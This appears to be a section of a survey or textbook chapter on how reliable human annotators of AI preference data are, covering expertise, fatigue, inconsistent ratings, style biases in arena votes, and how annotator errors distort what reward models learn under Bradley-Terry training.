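Developers who select annotators by self-reported expertise may not get more accurate ones. In the pronoun study, online workers who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who claimed none were right 69.0%. A group of local students with relevant training reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. The study suggests that the online workers did not realize from the recruitment platform's category, "English language", that the researchers wanted people who knew linguistics.

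If the questions were equally hard for both groups, these rates imply a reliability scale about 1.8 times as high for the students. One student's answer also carries nearly three times as much information about which option is right (0.29 bits, compared with 0.11).

Developers commonly use attention checks to find careless annotators. *Play Favorites* planted answers with obvious flaws and removed raters who repeatedly missed them. Such checks don't detect annotators who pay attention but lack the knowledge to judge an answer.

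Reliability also changes over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native Setswana-speaking students as they labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Their agreement (κ) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped considering each tweet separately. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement held steady, so their speed did not indicate how reliable they were.

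The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. κ was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the spread-out labelling to coursework deadlines and exams. Students who labelled a tweet in the same minute may also have been in the same room, so part of the 0.98 could come from conversation. These were sentiment labels, but comparing two long answers would be no less tiring.

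Even a fresh annotator may hold a preference only loosely. In Wu's study, 50 participants chose between pairs of answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which mentioned the planet Venus. The rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, was then swapped in, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Missing the swap is understandable, since the page did not show the two answers side by side, and it doesn't prove that the original choice was poor. But it means a plausible written reason is weak evidence that an annotator judged well.

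In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had scored the same thing more than once. One person in PRISM scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. It is less certain how common such swings are. The main analysis found a difference of at least 15 points in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold found a difference that large in 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

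Wording also affected people's ratings. For the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), 100 people in the United States rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of these requests to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrasing of it.

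Ghafouri and colleagues could not find a distinct group of bad annotators for a developer to remove, and age, education, politics and psychological measures barely predicted who would be inconsistent. In their statistical model, differences between harm topics accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in consistency as lasting differences between people did, so a single reliability score per annotator would miss most of that variation.

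### How much disagreement is error?

Zhang and colleagues read a sample of pairs that annotators had disagreed on and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. They counted a disagreement as real only if at least one annotator had a clear preference. By that definition, annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The table gives the share of disagreements that each cause contributed to. The shares add up to more than 100% because a disagreement can have several causes.

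| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Helping or refusing | 5% | 4% |
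| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Only the last category concerns plain mistakes in the answers. Annotators disagree about these because some miss them or think them unimportant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotator error. One user wants 50 words about necklaces and another wants 350, and both may be choosing well. Chew and colleagues extend their framework to allow for this by letting the true label differ between annotators.

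This conclusion applies only to disagreements, not to all labels. If all four annotators miss the same false statement, they agree, and the pair never enters the sample. We also can't tell from the categories whether a person who chose the longer answer liked the detail or didn't realize that the shorter one was more accurate. The share of wrong labels could therefore be well above an estimate based on 14% or 24% of the disagreements. Zhang and colleagues also used a small sample, building their categories from 100 pairs per dataset and checking them on 50 more.

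Ghafouri and colleagues take a less charitable view of disagreement. For the 150 requests in *PluriHarms*, they repeatedly drew five annotators and compared their majority verdict on whether a request is harmful with the verdict of the full pool. Drawing from the more consistent half of the annotators reversed the verdict for 17 requests, or about 11%, and drawing from the less consistent half reversed it for 11. This weakens their most quoted result, that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the verdict for 18.6% of requests, because it takes both counts together to reach roughly that figure.

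Ghafouri and colleagues' definition of inconsistency is also open to question. They checked whether a person's ratings within one topic, such as privacy, were as spread out as that person's ratings of randomly chosen requests. But someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones would also have a wide spread. The more consistent half of raters also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering out inconsistent raters would make the labels stricter. Without an answer key, it is unclear whether stricter labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would improve a reward model.

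Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, looked for outright mistakes in Anthropic's dataset by having eight high-scoring reward models judge every pair. For 7% of the labels, all eight models preferred the answer that the annotator had rejected, and for another 19%, at least five did. In one pair, a user asks what to buy their dog for Christmas. The annotator rejected an answer that suggested a dog bed and toys, and chose one that advised the user to talk with the dog and let it say what it needs.

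Three people then relabelled 160 pairs, with the added options "both are good" and "both are bad". They mostly agreed with the reward models. Among the pairs where all eight models and the three people disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to clear human mistakes. Even if that share applied to every label that all eight models disagreed with, such mistakes would make up only about 4.5% of the dataset. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in taste or standards, and from pairs where both answers were harmful or useless, so the original annotators had to choose almost arbitrarily.

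To clean the dataset, Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that all eight models opposed. They removed harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the annotator, and kept the disagreements that looked like matters of taste. They then trained a language model on the result, HH-Clean, using DPO. GPT-4o compared its answers to 100 test prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels, and judged them at least as good 77% of the time.

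That is a real improvement in GPT-4o's grading, but people did not judge these answers. Reward models chose which labels to change, so any preference they share with GPT-4o, such as one for longer answers, would count as a gain. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the 72% was measured on the original test labels and the 83% on the cleaned ones. The cleaned labels are easier to predict because the cleaning removed or reversed many of the labels that disagreed with reward models' predictions.

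## Which qualities of an answer do annotators notice, and which do they miss?

An annotator who compares two answers judges several qualities at once, and may judge some well and others badly. Suppose half the pairs in a set differ only in fluency and half only in factual accuracy. One group of annotators picks the better answer 75% of the time on both kinds. Another group always picks the more fluent answer but guesses at random on accuracy. Both groups are right 75% of the time overall, but only the first group's labels favour accurate answers, which becomes clearer as a developer collects more of them. Collecting more labels from the second group would add no information about accuracy.

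Annotators in the second group miss accuracy, which they care about but could not or did not check. They may respond instead to surface features visible at a glance, such as length, formatting, confident tone or the number of citations. Their labels will then favour false answers whenever those look better, as with the polished but wrong answer in the earlier example.

### Confident tone and factual errors

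Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people find. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive, or gave no direction about tone. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which outputs contained errors. Hosking and colleagues also carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused to answer.

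| Tone of the output | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: careful check | Misstates the request: crowd | Misstates the request: careful check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd flagged factual errors less than a third as often in assertive outputs as in uncertain ones, although the careful check found more errors in the assertive outputs. The careful check's percentages correspond to only 6 of 48 uncertain outputs and 14 of 57 assertive ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The checkers also knew what the experiment was about. For both reasons, it is unclear whether the assertive outputs contained more errors. But the crowd's figures come from about five times as many outputs, and even if the true error rate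 was the same for both kinds, the crowd flagged errors far less often in the assertive ones.

Complicated language did not have this effect. The crowd flagged factual errors in 5.1% of outputs written in simple words and 4.4% of those full of technical terms.

In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowers an overall score. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten types of error, and a different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the score from a weighted sum of the errors and sets the weakest weights to zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request also lowered it, but much less.

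This low weight may mean that raters noticed factual errors and thought them minor, or that they missed them. The regression can't distinguish these explanations, because crowdworkers also marked the errors, and they agreed with one another least on factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, against 0.94 for refusals). Unreliable marks make errors look less important than they are. The comparison with the careful check suggests that missed errors explain much of the low weight.

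Annotators also let their general impression of an answer affect how they judge its particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output a model had written for a different request. These outputs were off topic but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors. A developer who asks separately about accuracy may therefore get ratings that partly reflect the annotators' overall impression.

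### Factual errors against short or clumsy answers

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared factual errors with faults of style. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected the versions by hand where needed. Some versions contained factual errors, some contained the mistakes of an English learner, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100. 377 crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country made 200.

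The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The table shows how often the correct 100-word answer should beat each alternative based on these ratings, with a tie counting as half a win.

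| Alternative to the correct 100-word answer | Crowd | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| About three minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| About three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct but half as long | 67% | 68% |

Halving an answer's length lowered its rating by about the same amount in both groups. But the graduates penalised major factual errors more than any other fault in the table, while the crowd penalised them slightly less than clumsy grammar. The ratings imply that, given a short correct answer and a longer one with major errors, the crowd would prefer the longer one 58% of the time and the graduates would prefer the correct one 69% of the time. The graduates' figures could easily be off by ten points, since some versions appeared in only 28 of their comparisons, but the gap between the groups on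 major errors is larger than that.

When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd's ratings for short answers with major errors (955) and short correct answers (963) were nearly identical. This suggests that the crowd mostly failed to detect the errors, rather than noticing them and forgiving them for the sake of a fuller answer.

Both experiments used models from 2023. Current models seldom make grammatical mistakes or invent Floga, so their remaining errors are probably harder to spot than the ones these crowdworkers missed. Later work studies large collections of real votes instead of planted faults. Nobody knows which answers in these collections were correct, but researchers can measure which surface features correlate with winning.

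### Separating style from the model that wrote the answer

Most of these votes come from arenas, public websites where a person puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Counting which answers win would not separate the effect of an answer's length from the quality of the model that wrote it. If the best models also write the longest answers, long answers will win often even if nobody cares about length.

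The usual solution is to add style to the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this for Chatbot Arena, the largest such site, which later became LMArena. The log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's are

θ_A − θ_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Here θ is each model's rating. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, such as length or the number of headings, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the weight of the corresponding feature. The regression estimates the ratings and weights together.

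Suppose model M always writes 200 words more than model N. We can't tell from votes between the two whether people like M's content or its length, because a higher rating for M and a positive weight on length predict the same choices. To estimate the weight, we need answers where the difference in length varies. If M wins more often than usual when it writes 400 words more than N, and less often when it writes 100 words fewer than N, the estimated weight on length is positive.

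Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena, with and without adjusting for model ratings. Before the adjustment, an answer whose sentences were one standard deviation longer on average had 23.7% higher odds of winning. The adjustment reduced this to 2.3%, which could have been due to chance. Nearly all of the apparent preference for long sentences arose because popular models tended to write them.

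But the remaining weights are still associations, because the ratings account only for what is constant about a model, and the quality of its answers varies from question to question. M may write 400 words more than N on one question because it worked through the problem step by step and N guessed. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so any preference for M's better reasoning adds to the weight on length. LMSYS gives this example as a possible flaw in its method.

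### What arena votes reward

In LMSYS's 2024 analysis of four style features, length had by far the largest weight in predicting which answer annotators preferred. Its weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56% of the time instead of 50%. Lists, headings and bold text had weights of 0.03 or less when length was also included. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

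Arena's *Sentiment Control* later adjusted the ranking for emoji and tone as well. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta had customised this Llama version "to optimize for human preference".

The French analysis, by Zilinskas and colleagues, is the most detailed so far. It used 137,293 votes comparing 116 models from the July 2026 data release, excluding ties, and measured only the text a person could see when voting. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words.

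| Feature | Formatting feature fitted alone | All formatting features together | Length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The figures shrink from left to right because long answers tend to contain more bold text, headings and lists, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. The last figure for lists could be due to chance. The results for bold text and vocabulary variety were the most consistent across different versions of the analysis.

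Each of these associations is modest. An 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance to 52.6%. But models differ consistently in style, so small advantages add up over thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43.

Bold text mattered less after a longer conversation. It raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one question, but by only 3.1% when they had asked two or more. The effect of vocabulary variety shrank less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely on visible structure until they have seen more of how the models behave. But people choose whether to continue, so those who vote later may differ in other ways, including what they ask.

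### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations are a clearer test than bold text because a researcher can check whether the source supports the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,600 votes on models that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often, and the number of citations had a weight of 0.209.

For about 800 conversations, researchers retrieved the cited pages and had a language model judge whether each page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. In the model of annotators' preferences, supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Either weight raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

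People did distinguish between kinds of source. Answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow won slightly more often, and those that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often. A reader can see the site's name in a link, but has to open the page to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. An answer that makes more claims has room for more citations, both supporting and irrelevant, so part of the 0.27 may reflect a preference for answers that cover more ground. That preference does less to explain why the two weights are nearly equal. If voters had commonly opened the sources, supporting citations should have had a clearly larger weight than irrelevant ones.

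Style adjustments made for chat also do not necessarily suit search. In August 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) announced that its search ranking would use the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula by default, because style had different effects in search.

### When length and formatting are merits

One objection to this evidence is that people may prefer longer, well-formatted answers because those answers are better. A longer answer can contain more correct information, and headings help a reader find it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which visual cues such as headings and emphasis helped people remember and apply what they read. Those people were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between answers, but bold text could help an arena user in the same way.

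Several findings fit this view. In the French data, being longer helped an answer much more when both answers were short (+44.6%) than when both were long (+6.3%), as expected if the extra words supply something missing. In *Search Arena*, the weight on length was 0.156 for simple factual questions and 0.334 overall, so people favored longer answers less when a date or a name was enough. Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length only until the outputs became repetitive.

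People don't always choose the longer answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found no noticeable difference in average length between the answers their annotators preferred and those they rejected. The annotators tended to favour more accurate answers when comparing two directly, and denser answers when scoring them one at a time. The study capped answers at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so length had little room to vary.

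Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting arena rankings for style made them agree less with tests of ability that involve no votes, which suggests that style is not pure bias. They compared the arena rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried.

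None of these drops from formatting was large enough to rule out chance, and the index didn't include GPT-5.3, one of the models that moved most. A benchmark also measures a model's general ability, and people can reward a good model for the wrong feature of a particular answer. Still, the result counts against treating a style-adjusted ranking as the true one, because some of what the adjustment removes is probably quality.

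The objection is much weaker for tone and citations. A reader may benefit from a longer explanation or a clear heading, but gains nothing when a false statement sounds confident or a link leads to an irrelevant page. The main evidence that annotators miss some qualities therefore comes from the error-checking experiments, with weaker support from the citation weights. The arena weights for length and bold text fit either explanation.

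### Designs that can tell the two apart

Researchers can isolate the effect of style by holding the content fixed. For example, an arena could remove the bolding from randomly chosen answers without changing any words, so that any difference in votes would come from the bolding. Zilinskas and colleagues call for such an experiment and predict a larger effect after one question than after several. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrites each of a set of scientific research proposals in several styles, but it tests LLM judges, not people.

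Wu and Aji's short answers do not meet this standard, because cutting an answer from 100 words to 50 also removes content. Their factual edits come closer. Because they combined several levels of factual error with two lengths, they could also compare a short correct answer with a longer wrong one, and these pairs best show which quality decides the choice.

Holding the content fixed shows whether a feature changes people's choices, but not whether they are mistaken to prefer it. Finding that out requires a reference judgement from someone who has checked the answers against sources. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave language models fact-checking tools and had them compare long factual answers. The models matched the verified labels more often than human annotators did. Changing the instructions alone also raised GPT-4o's agreement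 with those labels, from 63% to 78%.

In fields without verifiable answers, researchers can deliberately produce answers of different quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared the results. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time. This design separates quality from length only if the better documents are not usually longer.

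Researchers can also record what annotators read before they choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimates how long people spend on each word of two answers. In one example, a user asks for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other says that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The annotator spent extra time on the odd mayonnaise phrase, then chose that answer.

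## When does unequal reliability change what the reward model learns?

Some annotator errors only blur a reward model's scores, while others lead it to rank worse answers above better ones. The earlier example, which compared a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one, can show the difference if length replaces polish. Correctness still earns 3 points of true reward, and length earns 1. A correct long answer is therefore worth 4 points, a correct short one 3, a wrong long one 1 and a wrong short one 0. The correct short answer is worth 2 points more than the wrong long one, so annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model and notice both qualities choose it 88% of the time.

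The table compares these annotators with two less reliable groups. In one group, a random 20% of labels are reversed. In the other, only 30% of annotators check facts, and the rest judge by length alone. The last two rows give the points a reward model would learn from unlimited labels if every kind of answer were compared with every other kind equally often.

| | Everyone notices both qualities | 20% of labels reversed | 30% check facts |
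|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beats wrong, same length | 95% | 77% | 64% |
| Long beats short, equally correct | 73% | 64% | 73% |
| Correct and short beats wrong and long | 88% | 73% | 45% |
| Correct and long beats wrong and short | 98% | 79% | 81% |
| Points learned for correctness | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Points learned for length | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

### Random reversals shrink the scores

If an annotator would choose the better answer with probability p, and a fraction f of labels come out reversed, the recorded label favours the better answer with probability

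f + (1 − 2f)p.

As long as f is below one half, this share is above 50% whenever p is. With f = 0.2, the correct short answer's share falls from 88% to 73%, which is still a majority. The reward model learns 1.2 points for correctness and 0.4 for length. Both are 2.5 times too small, but correctness still earns three times as many points as length. A developer who also divided the drift penalty τ by 2.5 would get almost the same policy as from the true reward.

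Reversing a fraction f of the labels multiplies the better answer's lead over 50% by 1 − 2f, so detecting a small lead takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels. It takes 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are reversed, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

### Missed errors change the order

In the other group, the 30% who check facts choose the correct short answer 88% of the time. The remaining 70% see only that it is shorter, and choose it 27% of the time. Together they choose it

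0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.45

of the time, so the wrong long answer wins.

When two answers differ only in correctness, the correct one wins 64% of the time, a log-odds of 0.56. When they differ only in length, the longer one wins 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1, because everybody notices length. Length therefore counts for more than correctness in these labels, although every annotator who noticed both would put correctness first. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the estimate of 45% more precise. The figure for real crowdworkers may be similar, since Wu and Aji's ratings implied that a short correct answer would win 42% of the time against a longer one with major errors.

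As in the earlier example of fluency and accuracy, the overall error rate doesn't show the problem. Averaged over the six pairings of the four kinds of answer, 67% of this group's labels favour the better answer. Reversing a random 28% of perfectly informed labels would also give 67%, but the correct short answer would still beat the wrong long one two times in three.

The wrong long answer wins most of its comparisons with the correct short one when fewer than about 38% of annotators check facts. This threshold depends on how many points the visible quality, here length, adds to an answer's score. If length added 0.2 points instead of 1, the wrong answer would win most comparisons only when fewer than about 10% of annotators checked.

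### Hard questions and more capable reward models

Annotators may also check facts on some questions but not others. Suppose half the questions in a dataset are easy and half are hard, and 90% of annotators check facts on the easy ones but only 10% on the hard ones. The correct short answer then beats the wrong long one 82% of the time on easy questions and 33% on hard ones, an average of 57%.

A simple reward model that can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones learns the average and ranks the correct answer first on both. A more capable model learns that only 33% of the labels on hard questions favour the correct answer, so it ranks the wrong answer first on half the dataset. Developers commonly test a reward model by how often it predicts labels it has not seen, and on this test the more capable model would look better, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% for the simple one.

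Recognising hard questions helps, however, if annotators are simply more erratic on them. Suppose that everyone notices both qualities, but the reliability scale β is 0.2 on hard questions and 1 on easy ones, and that pairs on hard questions differ only in correctness while pairs on easy questions differ only in length. The correct answer wins 65% of the time on hard questions, and the long answer wins 73% of the time on easy ones. A reward model with a single weight for each quality learns 0.6 points for correctness and 1 for length, so it scores a wrong long answer above a correct short one, even though most annotators chose the better answer in every pair.

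If both kinds of pair appeared in both fields, a reward model that distinguished the fields could learn 0.6 and 0.2 for hard questions and 3 and 1 for easy ones, so correctness would come first in both. Extra capacity can therefore correct for annotators who are less consistent about everything in a field, but if annotators miss one quality there, it makes the model reproduce that error more closely.

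Extra capacity also doesn't help when no set of scores fits the comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has one score and the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two scores, so the log-odds around any loop of answers must add up to zero. When only 30% of annotators check facts, the log-odds are −0.19 for correct-short over wrong-long, 1 for wrong-long over wrong-short, and −0.56 for wrong-short over correct-short, which add up to 0.25.

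*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies this kind of conflict. It splits a reward model's excess loss, meaning how far its loss is above the lowest possible for the pooled labels, into two parts. One part arises when the model represents different answers as if they were the same, and it shrinks as the representation becomes more detailed. The other arises from comparisons that a single set of scores cannot reconcile, and it can grow as more detail exposes more of them. This pattern appeared in simulated data and in people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Because the loss measures fit to the pooled labels, a model with no excess loss would still reproduce the annotators' 45%.

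### When the order survives

A reward model can have the wrong scores and still rank every pair of answers correctly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, call this order consistency. Writing r̂ for the learned reward and r for the true one, it requires that for any two answers

(r̂(A) − r̂(B)) × (r(A) − r(B)) > 0.

The product is positive when both gaps have the same sign. Order consistency is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, because stretching or squeezing the scores doesn't change which answer comes first.

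Sun and colleagues show that learning to match annotators' choices also leads to the true order of the answers if the chance of a correct choice depends only on the size of the true reward gap, increases with it, and never falls below 50%. Randomly reversed labels meet these conditions. The annotators who mostly miss factual errors violate them because they choose the better answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 45% when it is 2, 64% when it is 3, and 81% when it is 4.

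Differences between annotators do not have to break the assumption. Suppose the reliability scale β varies between annotators, as Liu and colleagues allow, but is positive for all of them. If the developer also assigns pairs at random, the pooled chance of a correct choice is an average of curves that each rise with the gap, so it rises too. Mixing careful and careless annotators then compresses the scores but keeps them in the right order.

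Random assignment matters here. If careful annotators mostly compare birthday messages and careless ones mostly compare medical answers, the medical labels will be less reliable, and the reward model can fail to learn the true order, as with the hard questions.

In general, a developer can make up for errors unrelated to the content of the answers by collecting more labels. Errors tied to a particular quality or field change what the scores measure, and to correct for them the developer needs to know something about which quality or field annotators judge badly.

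Sun and colleagues' numerical guarantee is harder to apply to real labels than their general argument. The guarantee requires that the reward model match more than 85% of the labels and that annotators be right more than about 90% of the time on most pairs. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the example, a label depends on whether the annotator checked the facts, but the reward model never receives that information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, what instructions they had, or which quality they focused on.

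They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that gives each answer's average chance of beating the others. The result assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and every pair compared equally often. When 30% of annotators check facts, the Borda counts are 72% for the correct long answer, 55% for the wrong long one, 45% for the correct short one and 28% for the wrong short one.

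This ranking can be wrong even when a majority is right about every pair. If 40% of annotators check facts, most choices favour the better answer in all six pairings, and the correct short answer beats the wrong long one 51% of the time. But the wrong long answer does slightly better than the correct short one against the other two kinds of answer, so its Borda count is 51% and the correct short one's is 49%. The reward model therefore ranks the wrong long answer higher until about 43% of annotators check facts. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist in general.

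They also showed that if hidden context adds independent random variation to each answer's value, with the same distribution for every answer, the learned order matches the order of average values under mild conditions. But they proved that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels, because a choice records which answer a person preferred but not by how much.

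A reward model can rank options too low because they are hard to judge. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered options from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth twice its number in half of cases and nothing in the other half, so its average value was still its number. The learned scores followed the Borda count, which is based on how often an option wins comparisons, instead of the average values. The option at 0.9 wins half its comparisons, the same as the option at 0.4.

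The researchers found a practical effect in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. Annotators labelled some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but an ordinary reward model is not given the criterion used for each pair. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

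Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of one score. In one version, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in value for the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. Developers can treat a low percentage as a sign that something outside the text is affecting the choices. In another version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut the jailbreak rate to 13%, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

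That kind of caution works for jailbreaks because harmful answers are the ones on which the labels disagree. It would fail in the fact-checking example. Annotators who check facts value the correct short answer at 3 points and the others value it at 0, while everyone values the wrong long answer at 1. Scoring each answer from the bottom of its range would therefore favour the wrong one. Disagreement can reveal hidden context, but it does not show which annotators are right.

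Pooling can also produce a target that no annotator wants. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), one simulated annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. A model trained on their combined choices as if they came from one person learns to serve lukewarm coffee. The researchers repeated the experiment with one simulated annotator who preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens and another who preferred 30 to 50, and the trained language model often wrote sentences of medium length. They separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed to separate the two annotators in the sentence experiment.

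### How accurate must the model of the annotator be?

Developers will never have a perfect description of how people choose, and in the worst case a slightly wrong one can do serious damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for systems that infer a reward from watching a person act. The person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to what the system assumes and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof applies when the possible actions form a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. It constructs a person who departs from the assumed behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset.

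Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they proved a more hopeful result for better-behaved cases. Let θ be the numbers that define the true reward and θ̂ the inferred ones. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how much the person's actual choice probabilities differ from the assumed ones. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this requires that once a rise in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise never makes it more attractive again. Under this condition, a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

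They tested this on simulated biases and on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers made their model of the players more accurate.

The limit is of little use when most annotators miss factual errors, because the mismatch is then large. With the true rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of annotators will choose the correct short answer, but only 45% do. The learned reward's distance from the true reward is also a poor guide to whether it keeps the same order. In the example, the squared error in the two learned weights is 3.6 for random reversals and 5.8 for missed facts. Random reversals therefore produce about 60% as much error as missed facts, even though they leave the order intact.

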